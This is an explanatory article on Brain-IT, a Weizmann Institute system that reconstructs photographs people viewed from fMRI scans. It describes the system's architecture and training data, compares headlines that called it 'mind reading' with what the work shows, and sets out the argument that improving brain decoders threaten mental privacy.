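# Brain-IT, "mind-reading" headlines and the debate over mental privacy

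## How Brain-IT turns a brain scan into a picture

Brain-IT is an artificial intelligence system that takes a recording of a person's brain activity and produces an approximate copy of the photograph the person was looking at. Roman Beliy, Amit Zalcher, Jonathan Kogman, Navve Wasserman and Michal Irani built it in Irani's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. They posted their paper in October 2025, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026 and publicized it that September, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*. Some coverage presented the system as mind reading, as Jeffay (2026) did in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*, and some commentators saw a threat to mental privacy, meaning a person's control over access to their own thoughts, feelings and other mental states. Others objected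 that the system does not read minds. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) wrote in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית* that the study reconstructs pictures people viewed in an experiment and does not demonstrate any general decoding of thoughts. Much of this disagreement depends on what goes into the system and what each of its parts contributes to the finished picture.

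### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen rather than neurons' electrical signals. Blood flow brings extra oxygen to active neurons, and the scanner detects the change. This response lags behind the neural activity by several seconds and takes several more to fade, so the responses to pictures shown in quick succession overlap. Each scan of the brain also takes about two seconds, according to a statement by Irani carried in Cailian Press's *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), whereas video frames change dozens of times a second, a contrast Irani also drew. Brain-IT works on still photographs rather than video.

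The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number for each. In the recordings behind Brain-IT, a voxel measures 1.8 millimetres on a side. That is tiny for brain imaging, but each voxel still contains a great many neurons, and its number blends the activity of all of them.

Researchers build two kinds of model on such data. A decoder predicts what a person saw, heard or imagined from the recorded activity. An encoder predicts the activity that a picture or other stimulus should produce. Fitting either model to a particular person takes calibration data, which are recordings of that person's brain paired with known stimuli. Decoding is harder because a picture more or less determines the average response of each voxel, while a noisy scan is compatible with a great many pictures. A decoder therefore needs a way to select one.

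In recent systems, an image generator, usually a diffusion model, determines much of what the picture looks like. Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* describes how such a model trains on images with added noise, something like television static, until it can build an image from static alone. Stable Diffusion, which appeared in August 2022, was trained on billions of captioned photographs. Such a generator has learned what photographs look like before it receives any brain data. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) warn in *Brain-IT* that it can produce a realistic image even when brain activity gives it little guidance. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence that the scan contained detailed information.

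### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The Brain-IT team trained and tested its system on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of fMRI recordings that other researchers made at the University of Minnesota. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset. The scanner had a magnetic field of 7 tesla, compared with 3 tesla in older studies, and a stronger field gives a cleaner signal. The scanner covered the whole brain every 1.6 seconds.

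Allen and colleagues scanned 14 volunteers, ranked them on six measures such as head movement and the strength of their brain responses, and invited the top eight to take part. Their later analysis indicated that data quality would have been substantially worse without this selection. The participants were 19 to 32 years old, six were women, and all had normal or corrected vision, according to *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*. They gave written consent, and a university ethics board approved the protocol. The data licence covers research and education, according to *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*.

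Each participant was to view 10,000 colour photographs three times each, in 40 sessions over a year. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next. Participants kept their eyes on a central dot and reported whether they had seen each picture earlier in the experiment. They answered more than 99 percent of the time, so the scans recorded people who were paying attention to a task.

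Each person's 10,000 pictures were meant to include 9,000 that no one else saw and 1,000 shared by all eight, for a planned total of 73,000 (8 × 9,000 + 1,000). The number actually shown was 70,566, because four participants completed only 30 to 32 sessions. Most descriptions of the dataset still give 73,000, and Beliy and colleagues likewise count about 73,000 pairs of picture and scan. Brain-IT's published scores are averages over the four participants who finished.

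Following earlier work on the dataset, the team trained Brain-IT on the unique pictures and kept the 1,000 shared ones for testing, so the system had to reconstruct photographs that were absent from its training pairs. Both sets come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes used in computer-vision research. The test therefore measures how well Brain-IT reconstructs new examples of a familiar kind of picture.

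Measurement noise limits how much of a picture can be recovered from a brain scan. Allen and colleagues estimated a "noise ceiling", the share of the variation in a voxel's responses that comes from the picture rather than from noise. For a typical voxel in the visual cortex, it was 36 percent after averaging over three viewings. Even a perfect encoder's predictions would therefore correlate with that voxel's measured responses at only about 0.60 (the square root of 0.36). Single voxels are unreliable, but decoders work as well as they do because they combine tens of thousands of them, whose responses carry complementary information about different parts and properties of the scene.

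### Earlier decoders

Brain-IT was meant to solve a problem found in early image decoders, which date back nearly two decades. The simplest decoders were classifiers. A classifier trained on scans of people viewing houses and faces can tell a house from a face, but it cannot identify an animal or a tree. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* contrasts this limit with the 2008 approach of Kendrick Kay and colleagues. Kay's group built an encoder from Gabor wavelets, simple filters that respond to edges of a given position, angle and size. The encoder predicted the brain response to each picture in a list of candidates, and the researchers picked the picture whose prediction best matched the real scan. They had two participants and used 1,750 greyscale pictures for training and 120 for testing. The method could identify pictures the model had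 never trained on, provided the right one was in the list.

Reconstruction doesn't rely on a list of candidate images. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes an early case in which Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues recovered simple patterns, out of 2^100 possible ones, from single scans. Thomas Naselaris, Shinji Nishimoto and others in Jack Gallant's group then extended reconstruction to natural photographs and film clips. (Kay and Naselaris later led the NSD project.) Around 2019, several groups, including Irani's, began using deep neural networks.

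The pictures began to look like photographs in 2023, when Yu Takagi and Nishimoto, and separately Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen, connected brain data to diffusion models. Fortune (2023) reported that Takagi and Nishimoto had to build new models for each of the four people whose scans they used. In 2024, MindEye2, by Paul Scotti and colleagues, shared one model across people and needed only an hour of scans from a new person.

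By then, according to Beliy and colleagues, the leading methods produced images that looked good but were often unfaithful to what the person had seen, with objects in the wrong place or the wrong colour and sometimes the wrong content. They blame this on the generator filling in missing details, and on earlier decoders compressing all voxels into a single summary of the scan before predicting anything about the picture. Most of Brain-IT's design addresses one of these two problems. The laboratory has since developed a successor, Brain-IT-VQA, which answers questions about a picture a person has seen; The Brief's *Reading minds to answer questions about what people see* (2026) dates it to May 2026.

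### The encoder, and scans that nobody recorded

Training begins with the Universal Brain Encoder, which Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*. It runs in the opposite direction from the finished system, from picture to brain activity. Given a picture and the label of one voxel in one person's brain, it predicts that voxel's response as a single number.

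Each voxel has its own list of 256 numbers, called its "voxel embedding". The list starts out random, and training adjusts it until the predictions for that voxel come close to the measurements. All voxels of all participants share the rest of the encoder, so the embedding has to hold whatever is particular to its voxel, such as whether the voxel responds to edges or to faces and whether its response depends on where something appears in the picture.

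A prediction takes three steps. First, an existing image-recognition network, DINOv2, converts the picture into features, taken from five of its layers so that they run from fine visual detail to general content. Second, the encoder uses the voxel's embedding to decide which regions of the picture count for this voxel, and averages the features with those regions weighted most heavily. A small network then processes the result. Third, the encoder weighs the features themselves. If *e* is the embedding, *v*ⱼ the value of feature *j* after the second step, and *k*ⱼ a learned vector belonging to that feature, then

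predicted response = Σⱼ (*e* · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ.

The more closely a feature's vector aligns with the voxel's embedding, the more that feature contributes. The encoder is trained both to reduce the squared error of its predictions and to match the shape of the pattern across voxels, with the second criterion given nine times the weight of the first.

Participants share all of the network except the embeddings, so their data can be pooled even if they saw different pictures. In the encoder paper, Beliy and colleagues report that the jointly trained encoder predicted every participant's responses better than encoders trained on that participant alone. On average, it captured 69 percent of the variation that could be predicted given the noise ceiling, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier model they compared it with. It does best in the early visual areas, which handle edges and local detail,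 and markedly worse in areas that respond to written words.

The embeddings also reflect what voxels respond to. When the researchers grouped the embeddings by similarity, some groups consisted of voxels that responded most to faces, others to food, text or outdoor scenes. The same groups appeared in different people, in nearby but not identical places. In a standard anatomical map, more than half the positions in each of these groups differed between the first two participants. Because the encoder sorts voxels by function, it can ignore these differences.

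Brain-IT uses the encoder for two purposes, one of which is to produce more training data. Because scanner time is expensive, the team took about 120,000 additional COCO photographs that no participant had viewed in a scanner and used the encoder to predict how each of the eight brains would respond. Each prediction, paired with its photograph, became a synthetic training example. On every pass through the training data, the system randomly selected one participant's predicted scan for each of these photographs. The synthetic examples cover about 120,000 photographs, compared with roughly 72,000 that participants saw in the scanner.

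Synthetic scans contain no new brain measurements. The encoder learned from the same recordings as the decoder, so it can only apply what it learned there to more scenes. Its designers also assume that the response to a picture does not depend on the pictures before it or on the day of the viewing. A synthetic scan therefore depends only on the photograph and the voxel, and a decoder cannot learn from it to detect whatever else was on a participant's mind that day.

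This matters little for reconstructing pictures. Beliy and colleagues gave predicted scans to MindEye, an earlier decoder trained only on real ones. Its reconstructions scored almost the same from predicted scans (0.710) as from measured scans (0.712) on a measure of perceptual difference, where lower is better. The extra photographs modestly improved Brain-IT's results on seven of eight measures. Other researchers have also used the technique, for example in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026).

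### From 40,000 voxels to 128 tokens

Brain-IT also uses the encoder to sort voxels for the decoder. In one example from the paper, a participant in the Minnesota scanner looked at a photograph of two giraffes. After standard processing, the response is a list of about 40,000 numbers, one for each voxel selected, mainly from the visual areas of the cortex. This list is all that Brain-IT receives about the photograph, and it leaves out activity in most of the rest of the brain.

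A statistical procedure called a Gaussian mixture model has already used the encoder's embeddings to assign each of the 40,000 voxels to one of 128 clusters. Voxels that respond to similar things share a cluster, even if they belong to different people's brains. The clusters reflect real similarities between voxels, but the researchers chose the number of clusters. They also tried 8, 16, 32, 64, 256 and 512, and the results changed little. Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca bere misli in riše slike iz možganov* (2026), a Slovenian report on the system, instead presented the 128 clusters as functional regions that the research had uncovered.

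Next, Brain-IT condenses each cluster into one "brain token", a list of 512 numbers. For this it has a second set of voxel embeddings, trained for decoding and quite different from the encoder's. It multiplies each voxel's embedding by the activity that the scanner measured there, so that a strongly active voxel contributes a long vector and a silent one contributes almost nothing. Then it adds up the vectors within the cluster, giving more weight to some than to others. In simplified form, the token for cluster *c* is

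*t*₍c₎ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ *e*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the voxels in the cluster, *a*ᵢ is the activity of voxel *i*, *e*ᵢ its embedding, and *w*ᵢ a weight that depends on how well the voxel's vector matches another learned vector belonging to the cluster as a whole. The response to the giraffes now consists of 128 tokens. Only the voxel embeddings differ from person to person, which is why the system can adapt to someone new with about an hour of scans.

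The tokens go into the Brain Interaction Transformer, the "IT" in Brain-IT. A transformer is a type of neural network, also used in language models, that updates each item in a set with information from the others, weighted by how relevant it has learned they are. Here the items are the brain tokens, so information about colour from one cluster, for example, can help interpret another that responds to shapes. A second set of tokens, the queries, draws information from the brain tokens. Each query is used to predict one feature of the picture, often at one particular location. Information about the upper left of the scene can therefore travel from the relevant voxels to the upper left of the reconstruction without passing through a single description of the whole scan, which addresses the complaint about overall summaries.

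### Layout, content and the finished picture

The team trained two of these transformers. They read the same scan and predict different things about it.

The low-level branch works out the rough arrangement of the scene. Its transformer predicts the features that VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, computes from a 112-by-112-pixel version of the photograph. VGG-16's early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and its later layers to larger forms. The transformer predicts features from five layers, at about 7,200 positions in total. It is trained to make its prediction for each position closer to the true features than to features from elsewhere.

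Brain-IT then uses a method called Deep Image Prior to turn the features predicted from the scan into an image. The method starts with an untrained neural network. The network produces an image, VGG computes that image's features, and the method adjusts the network to bring them closer to the predicted features. After 2,000 rounds, the output is a coarse picture. The one for the giraffe photograph shows the outlines of the two animals, and the one for a photograph of a computer has the colours of the screen and the desk.

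This branch uses no diffusion model, so the outlines of the giraffes cannot come from Stable Diffusion. They are not raw brain data either, because the transformer that predicted the features was trained on many photographs and will have learned what everyday scenes tend to look like.

The second transformer serves the semantic branch, which supplies the picture's content. It first learns to predict features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so the features reflect what things are as well as how they look. For the giraffe photograph, Brain-IT predicts 256 of these features, each tied to a patch of the image. The predicted features guide an image generator, a modified version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL that the team took from MindEye2. In a later stage, the team trains the transformer and the generator together solely to produce the right photograph,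 so the predictions no longer have to match CLIP's features.

Used alone, the semantic branch tends to produce the right kind of scene with the wrong colours or arrangement, and the low-level branch has the opposite weakness. Brain-IT can combine them because diffusion models settle the overall layout early and the details late. A generator normally starts from pure static, but Brain-IT enlarges the coarse picture of the two giraffes, adds a moderate amount of noise, and starts the generator from that. The noise leaves enough of the outlines to keep the animals in place but removes enough detail for the generator to redraw them as giraffes, guided by the semantic features.

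According to the laboratory's code page, WeizmannVision's *Brain-IT*, the encoder trains first. The clusters and synthetic scans follow, then the two transformers, and finally the transformer and generator together. Beliy and colleagues report decoder training times that add up to 60 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The encoder took about a day on an older chip. Many university groups could pay for that much computing, but the year of scanning that Brain-IT depends on would be much harder for them to fund.

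Finally, Brain-IT passes the merged picture through the standard Stable Diffusion XL model, which smooths textures and tidies up faces. In the paper's illustration, this step repairs a cat's eyes. The scan adds nothing further here, so the extra realism comes from the model's training on other photographs. The published code saves the "low_level", "semantic" and "enhanced" images separately for every scan, so anyone who runs it can compare the final image with the earlier coarse layout.

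## How a computing paper became "AI reads thoughts"

Beliy and colleagues posted the Brain-IT paper on 29 October 2025 for specialists in computer vision. They call their task "fMRI-to-image reconstruction" and their target the "seen" image, and the term "mind reading" does not appear in the main text. But before any journalist wrote about the work, the paper's opening paragraph already suggested that such reconstructions might eventually help researchers study mental imagery (picturing something that is not in front of the eyes), reveal the content of dreams, and help doctors assess patients with disorders of consciousness. The team tested none of these uses.

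The ICLR conference took place on 23–25 April 2026, and the publicity followed in September, according to Live Science. By the second week of October, a Russian newspaper and a Slovenian computer magazine had both published the claim that AI reads thoughts. Headline writers made most of the change from the paper's findings to that claim, but reporters made some of it in their articles, and some began at the Weizmann Institute.

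### The institute's wording

On 16 September 2026 Jeffay reported in the *Jewish Chronicle* that the institute described Brain-IT as "a 'mind-reading' AI model" and said it recreates a scene using only the viewer's brain activity. The institute itself put "mind-reading" in quotation marks, which signals that the term is loose, and the rest of its description makes clear that the person is looking at the scene. But the label is easier to repeat than the qualification. The institute's Canadian affiliate published a release with "the new science of mind reading" in its web address, and RT en Español's *Científicos logran "leer" el cerebro y reconstruir lo que vemos* (2026) links to it.

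Irani used the phrase more than two years before the press office did. In a lecture at the institute on 25 June 2024, *Reading Minds & Machines-AND-The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, Irani (2024) asked whether one can reconstruct the images a person saw from fMRI recordings. The "machines" half of the title referred to recovering a neural network's training data from its parameters. In both halves, "reading" meant extracting information from a system that holds it, which is narrower than overhearing someone's thoughts. But NEWSru.co.il (2026), in *ИИ-модель, разработанная израильскими учеными, распознает по фМРТ, что видит человек*, attributed to her the remark that mind reading is a good name for what the laboratory does, citing *MIT Technology Review*.

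Other researchers choose similar names. The earlier decoders that Beliy and colleagues use for comparison include MindEye, MindBridge, MindTuner and DREAM, and they also cite *Mind reader*, a 2022 paper by Sikun Lin, Thomas Sprague and Ambuj Singh. d'Oleire Uquillas was a little more guarded in *Reading Minds (Almost)*, Princeton University's publicity for a similar decoder, writing that the result was "not perfect mind reading". That phrase still treats the reconstruction of viewed pictures as an incomplete form of mind reading, when one could equally call it a different task.

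### The first days of October

*MIT Technology Review* covered the story on 1 October. Corky (2026), in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, reposted its headline and standfirst on the discussion site Drudge Retort. In the headline, the editors put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and specified that the tool reconstructs what someone is looking at. In the standfirst, they went further and wrote that scientists hope to reconstruct "inner thoughts, mental images, or even dreams". The preprint lists mental images and dreams among its possible uses, but not inner thoughts.

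The magazine also interviewed scientists from outside the project. Judy Illes, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, called the work "magnificent". Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who wrote *Mind reader* with two co-authors, found the results impressive but worried about what would follow if someone could extract thoughts secretly. Readers were divided in the same way almost immediately. Under Corky's post, one commenter quoted the words "inner thoughts" and answered "Yeah, no", while another asked about forced confessions.

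On 6 October Mark (2026), in *The computer that can read your mind*, reprinted the magazine's opening paragraphs on Investment Watch Blog under a new headline. The magazine wrote that the tool can "guess what you're looking at", but Mark's headline describes a computer that "recreates exactly" what you are looking at and drops the quotation marks around mind reading.

Other reports appeared almost daily and drew on different sources. The Russian technology site iXBT used the conference paper, and its 3 October report, *Учёные улучшили реконструкцию увиденных человеком изображений по активности мозга* (2026), is among the most careful. On 4 October, RT en Español published a report based on the institute's release, and NEWSru.co.il published one based on the magazine. The translation desk of the Russian newspaper Vek published *ИИ научился читать мысли по сканам мозга* (2026) on 5 October.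 On 7 October, the Swiss site watson.ch carried Diemer's (2026) piece from the German site t-online, *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn*. The same day, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi published a Malayalam report whose English page title is *Israeli Scientists Develop 'Brain-IT' AI System to Reconstruct Images from Thoughts* (2026).

The Slovenian magazine Monitor covered the story on 8 October, as did the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus in *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket* (2026). PCWPlus credits the technology site Notebookcheck, so its readers got an account of the paper drawn from another site's report. The Chinese outlets Cailian Press and Jiemian (2026) followed on 10 October with *AI“读心术”取得新进展*. Blizovsky published the Hayadan article on 11 October.

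In November, coverage shifted towards explanation. On 2 November, Oleksandr Haidamashko of the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal published *Штучний інтелект наближає нас до технології читання думок* (2026), which relies on an article in the German newspaper Merkur. Live Science published its report on 13 November.

### Headlines and texts

The table compares the headlines of twelve of these reports, in English translation where necessary, with the descriptions beneath them.

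| Report | Headline | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffay, 16 September | AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel | Pictures people viewed in a scanner; no demonstration with dreams or arbitrary thoughts |
| iXBT, 3 October | Scientists improve reconstruction of images a person has seen | Viewed photographs, with scores and a warning against a literal reading |
| NEWSru.co.il, 4 October | AI model recognises from fMRI what a person sees | Viewed pictures, with occasional mistakes |
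| RT en Español, 4 October | Scientists manage to "read" the brain and reconstruct what we see | Scans of people viewing scenes, but also "scenes of our mind" |
| Vek, 5 October | AI has learned to read thoughts from brain scans | Viewed pictures, then a discussion of AI that reads thoughts |
| Mark, 6 October | The computer that can read your mind | A tool that guesses what someone is looking at |
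| Monitor, 8 October | AI reads thoughts and draws pictures from the brain | Pictures shown to eight participants |
| PCWPlus, 8 October | "Mind-reading" AI reconstructs our memory images | Viewed pictures; an explicit denial that it reads thoughts |
| Cailian Press, 10 October | AI "mind-reading" breakthrough; is "dream reading" next? | Viewed pictures, with dreams as a future aim |
| Blizovsky, 11 October | Weizmann researchers reconstruct images from brain activity | Viewed pictures; no evidence about free thoughts, intentions or dreams |
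| Haidamashko, 2 November | AI brings us closer to thought-reading technology | Viewed pictures; not thought reading "in the classical sense" |
| Live Science, 13 November | This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures | Pictures people looked at |

All twelve texts include the essential fact that the pictures were ones people looked at, even the three with the boldest headlines (Vek, Mark and Monitor). Four other headlines put the word for reading, or for mind reading, in quotation marks. Another four do not mention mind reading, and Haidamashko's presents it as getting nearer.

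These twelve reports are not a representative sample of the world's press coverage of Brain-IT. One is in Ukrainian, a November article that does not mention privacy, and none is in Bulgarian, so they cannot show whether newspapers in either language discussed mental privacy in October.

Translation probably explains part of the difference between headlines. In English, "mind reading" can loosely mean any inference about what is in someone's head. The usual equivalents in Russian (*чтение мыслей*), Ukrainian (*читання думок*), Slovenian (*branje misli*) and Hungarian (*gondolatolvasás*) all contain the word for thought, so a faithful translation of the institute's label describes a machine that reads thoughts. The quotation marks are then the only sign of caution, and the editors of Vek and Monitor omitted them.

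### From "saw" to "thinks" and "remembers"

Some writers changed both the verb and its object. Mathrubhumi's summary describes a technology that identifies what a person sees in the mind, which becomes images "from thoughts" in the English page title. PCWPlus put "our memory images" in its headline. RT en Español wrote that Brain-IT translates "the scenes of our mind".

None of this matches the experiment, in which Beliy and colleagues reconstructed photographs that participants were looking at. Participants did have to remember pictures well enough to recognise repeats, but Brain-IT does not try to reconstruct what they remembered. Reconstructing what someone sees is easily confused with reading their thoughts, because a picture they are looking at is also, in an ordinary sense, in their mind. "Scenes of our mind" is vague enough to cover what Brain-IT does, but most readers will take it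 to mean much more.

Vek's article also goes from reconstructing pictures to reading thoughts without supporting the step. It opens with a reader looking at a photograph of a cat and the same picture being reconstructed from their brain activity a few seconds later. On privacy, it asks who can guarantee that, if AI can read your thoughts, nobody will use this against you. The article then describes researchers at Russia's Southern Federal University who recognise six silently spoken words, such as "up" and "left", from electrical recordings at the scalp with 78 percent accuracy. That work on inner speech is closer to Vek's headline than Brain-IT is, but it is a separate project that uses a different kind of measurement and is limited to those six words.

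Cailian Press also presented Brain-IT alongside other research. It cited a 2017 article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* on "brain-based mind reading" in court, which considered lie detection for defendants, prisoners and prospective jurors and warned of coercive uses. It also cited a 2022 conversation in which Kenneth Norman, a Princeton neuroscientist, suggested that patients with depression or anxiety could use feedback from their own brain activity to notice when their thinking turns negative. Each item is relevant to brain decoding in general, but a reader who sees them in one article could easily conclude that a single technology does all of these things.

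Concern about misuse spread along with the story. NEWSru.co.il raised the possibility of adapting the method to portable headsets that record the brain's electrical activity, and PCWPlus closed by asking how private the contents of our heads will remain. Vek kept the "if" in Sprague's warning. Diemer's headline, by contrast, begins with "very impressive", probably also Sprague's words. In the magazine, Sprague followed that praise immediately with the warning.

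### What the hour measures

The most widely repeated number in the coverage is one hour. In the paper, the team used one hour of data to adapt an already trained system to a new person. They had trained that system on many more hours of recordings from other participants.

RT en Español reported the hour of scans as the time the system takes to translate the scenes of our mind. Monitor got the hour right but added that Brain-IT carries out the whole reconstruction in much less time than older models, which does not follow from needing less data. NEWSru.co.il attributed the hour to the encoder, although the result in the paper concerns the decoder. Blizovsky seems to have anticipated the misunderstanding, and told readers that the figure does not mean anyone could build the entire system from an hour of scans.

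Another problem began with the institute's statement, which Jeffay quoted and Cailian Press translated. In it, Irani said that all other models need dozens of hours of scans before they can read someone new, while Brain-IT needs one hour. Several outlets repeated the claim. But MindEye2 had the one-hour figure in its subtitle two years earlier, and Beliy and colleagues themselves compare Brain-IT with one-hour versions of MindEye2 and MindTuner.

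Their comparison suggests what Irani may have meant. One of their tests uses CLIP, an image-recognition network, to check whether a reconstruction is more similar to the true picture than to another picture. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| System | Data from the new person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 79.2% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 96.4% |

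With one hour of data, Brain-IT matched the results MindEye2 achieved with forty. This is a substantial advance, and it supports the claim that earlier models needed dozens of hours of data to reach this quality, but not that they needed that much to work at all. "Comparable to 40 hours" refers to the older systems' results, since the table shows that Brain-IT itself does better with more data.

### An experiment in Minnesota

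Jeffay wrote that the Weizmann team showed participants in an MRI scanner pictures of a surfer, a clock tower, a giraffe, a banana next to a bowl and other things. The pictures do come from the test, but the people who saw them were participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset in Minnesota, and the Weizmann team used that dataset's public recordings.

The "new" people in the one-hour test were four of the Minnesota participants. The Israeli team treated each of them as new by using only an hour of that person's recordings, which is a legitimate way to test adaptation and a common one in machine learning. A reader of Jeffay's account might imagine instead that the team brought in volunteers, spent an hour with each and then reconstructed what they saw. The test leaves open how well the system would work with an ordinary person in another scanner. The Minnesota researchers had picked their eight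 participants partly for the quality of their scans.

Other reporters got this point right. iXBT, Haidamashko and Blizovsky all name the Natural Scenes Dataset, and Cailian Press explains that it is public and covers only eight people.

Vek's opening scene, in which the picture of the cat appears within seconds, also suggests a live demonstration, but Beliy and colleagues worked from stored recordings. Norman's group at Princeton, by contrast, set out to produce reconstructions within seconds while the person was still in the scanner, as d'Oleire Uquillas reported.

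Two outlets misdescribed the training. The AI learned from the original pictures and brain recordings, in pairs, and the team kept the test pictures out of the training pairs. PCWPlus reported that the AI saw neither the original pictures nor the original recordings while it was learning. The most likely explanation is that someone in the chain of retellings applied a true statement about the test to the training. In the paper, the encoder comes first and supplies predicted scans, from which the decoder then learns. NEWSru.co.il instead described a loop in which the encoder predicts a scan for, say, a picture of a leopard, the decoder tries to recover the picture, and the errors improve both models at once.

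### How accurate, and how many regions

Vek wrote that Brain-IT reproduces an object "almost perfectly", including its composition and colour. This claim also has a basis in the publicity, since the institute's release, as Cailian Press summarised it, credits the model with extremely high accuracy. In the paper, however, Beliy and colleagues wrote that the reconstructions "remain imperfect", with errors in fine detail and in what the picture shows, and they included a set of failures. NEWSru.co.il mentioned an error in which a dog came out as a goat.

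iXBT is unusual in giving its readers the scores. The correlation between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction was 0.386, where identical pictures would score 1, and the best earlier system had reached 0.322. So Brain-IT improved on its predecessors and remained far from a copy. (A low pixel score does not by itself make a picture unrecognisable, since a small shift in an object's position lowers it considerably.)

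Most readers will have judged the accuracy from the example pictures, which tend to be the good ones. Rachel Courtland, who shared the *MIT Technology Review* story on Bluesky the day it appeared, was amazed by the reconstructions and added that the selection "does not include the failures".

The claim about 128 "regions" of the brain has a similar history. Monitor, RT en Español and Vek all presented the number of voxel clusters as a discovery, although the researchers had chosen it. Blizovsky attributed to the team the statement that the encoder had identified 128 functional groups, so the overstatement probably began with the institute's publicity and reporters passed it on. iXBT was rightly cautious about a related result, that certain tokens in the model tend to specialise in faces, limbs or text. It called this a property of the model more than a new map of the visual cortex.

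### Early cautions and late headlines

Corrections were published before November. On 16 September, two weeks before the *MIT Technology Review* story, Jeffay noted that nobody had shown Brain-IT reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts, and that the result is "not a photograph being pulled out of the brain". The headline of the same article referred to an AI system that can 'read your mind'. On 3 October iXBT warned readers not to assume that the system can literally read a picture out of the brain after 15 minutes of data, the smallest amount the team tried.

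Blizovsky's article of 11 October goes further than either. Blizovsky includes a short Q&A, with a question about whether this is mind reading, and notes that the study was not a clinical trial in a broad population. No patients took part, although a common hope in the coverage is that Brain-IT will give paralysed people a way to communicate.

The headlines did not grow steadily more careful as such cautions accumulated. Haidamashko's article of 2 November describes the system in three different ways. According to the page title, which browsers and search engines display, AI reproduces images from a person's thoughts. According to the headline, AI is bringing thought-reading technology closer. In the text, Haidamashko explains that the system cannot read arbitrary memories, reflections or dreams, and that part of a picture's realism comes from the image generator. He also calls this a first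 step that could open much wider possibilities, which partly supports the headline but not the page title. Eleven days later, Live Science published a headline that did not mention thoughts or minds, though the article's first sentence still credits the tool with "eerie accuracy".

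## The case that brain decoding threatens mental privacy

Alongside praise, *MIT Technology Review*'s story of 1 October reported other scientists' concern that a similar approach could reveal "people's inner thoughts and mental imagery", potentially without their consent. Corky reposted this passage. Tommy Sprague, the neuroscientist at Santa Barbara, told the magazine that if anyone could "surreptitiously" find out what a person was thinking, a century and a half of science fiction might come true at any moment, which would be worrying in many ways.

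The warning concerns what researchers might build along the same lines as Brain-IT, which the magazine calls "a similar approach". It doesn't depend on Brain-IT being able to extract anyone's thoughts today. It also doesn't come from opponents of the research, since Sprague has co-written a paper on a decoder of this kind.

The strong version of the worry is that the direction of the research justifies action now, whatever today's system can do. Some headlines imply a weaker version, that Brain-IT already reads minds, but few people who have looked at the work believe it. Hintze, in *„Gedankenlesende“ KI rekonstruiert Bilder aus Gehirnaktivitätsdaten* (2026), rejects the weak version and comes close to the strong one, writing that Brain-IT is "of course" not real mind reading, but that such methods will improve and the consequences will change the whole of society. Shailee Jain, a computational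 neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point about an earlier decoder. She told Scientific American that it was nowhere near being useful to patients or to people with bad intentions, and added, "But we are getting better, day by day." Pointing out that Brain-IT only reconstructs pictures people have looked at therefore doesn't answer Hintze or Sprague.

### The argument from the trend

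Set out in full, the strong version goes like this:

1. Decoders recover more from a brain recording every few years.
2. They need less and less data from each new person.
3. Researchers are trying to extend them from what people see to what people imagine, dream and say to themselves, and will have at least some success.
4. Whoever holds a recording can keep it and run a better decoder on it later.
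5. Protection is easier to build before a technology spreads than afterwards.

Therefore governments, companies and laboratories should start protecting brain recordings now.

There is good evidence that decoders are improving and need less data. In March 2023, Fortune reported that Takagi and Nishimoto's method would take several scanning sessions for each person. Brain-IT now does as well with one hour of a person's data as a leading system from 2024 did with forty. Decoders that turn brain activity into text also need less data than before. Alexander Huth's group at the University of Texas trained one in 2023 on 16 hours of podcast listening per person, according to Crawford's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* ("Tech giants want to harvest your brain"), an essay that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation in September 2026. In June 2026, the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2 reported in *Слова без голосу*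 that an updated version needed about an hour. Since data requirements have fallen in two lines of research with different targets, the trend is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's method.

Brain-IT trains first on other people's recordings, so how much it can decode from one person's brain depends partly on what strangers have agreed to share. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, a 2017 commentary in *Nature* by Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues, warned that neural data from many willing sharers, combined with other personal data, could support good-enough conclusions about people who had chosen not to share. Brain-IT has not reached that point, because it still needs an hour of recordings from the person concerned. But if the warning is right, individual consent protects people less than it appears to.

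According to the magazine text that Mark reprinted, Irani hopes Brain-IT could help locked-in people (who are conscious but almost completely paralysed) to communicate, or let scientists re-create the content of dreams. Other groups already have early results. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* describes a system that writes sentences about what a person is seeing or picturing, and Costandi, in *Scientists Read Dreams*, reported that researchers had decoded some visual content from three sleepers' dreams.

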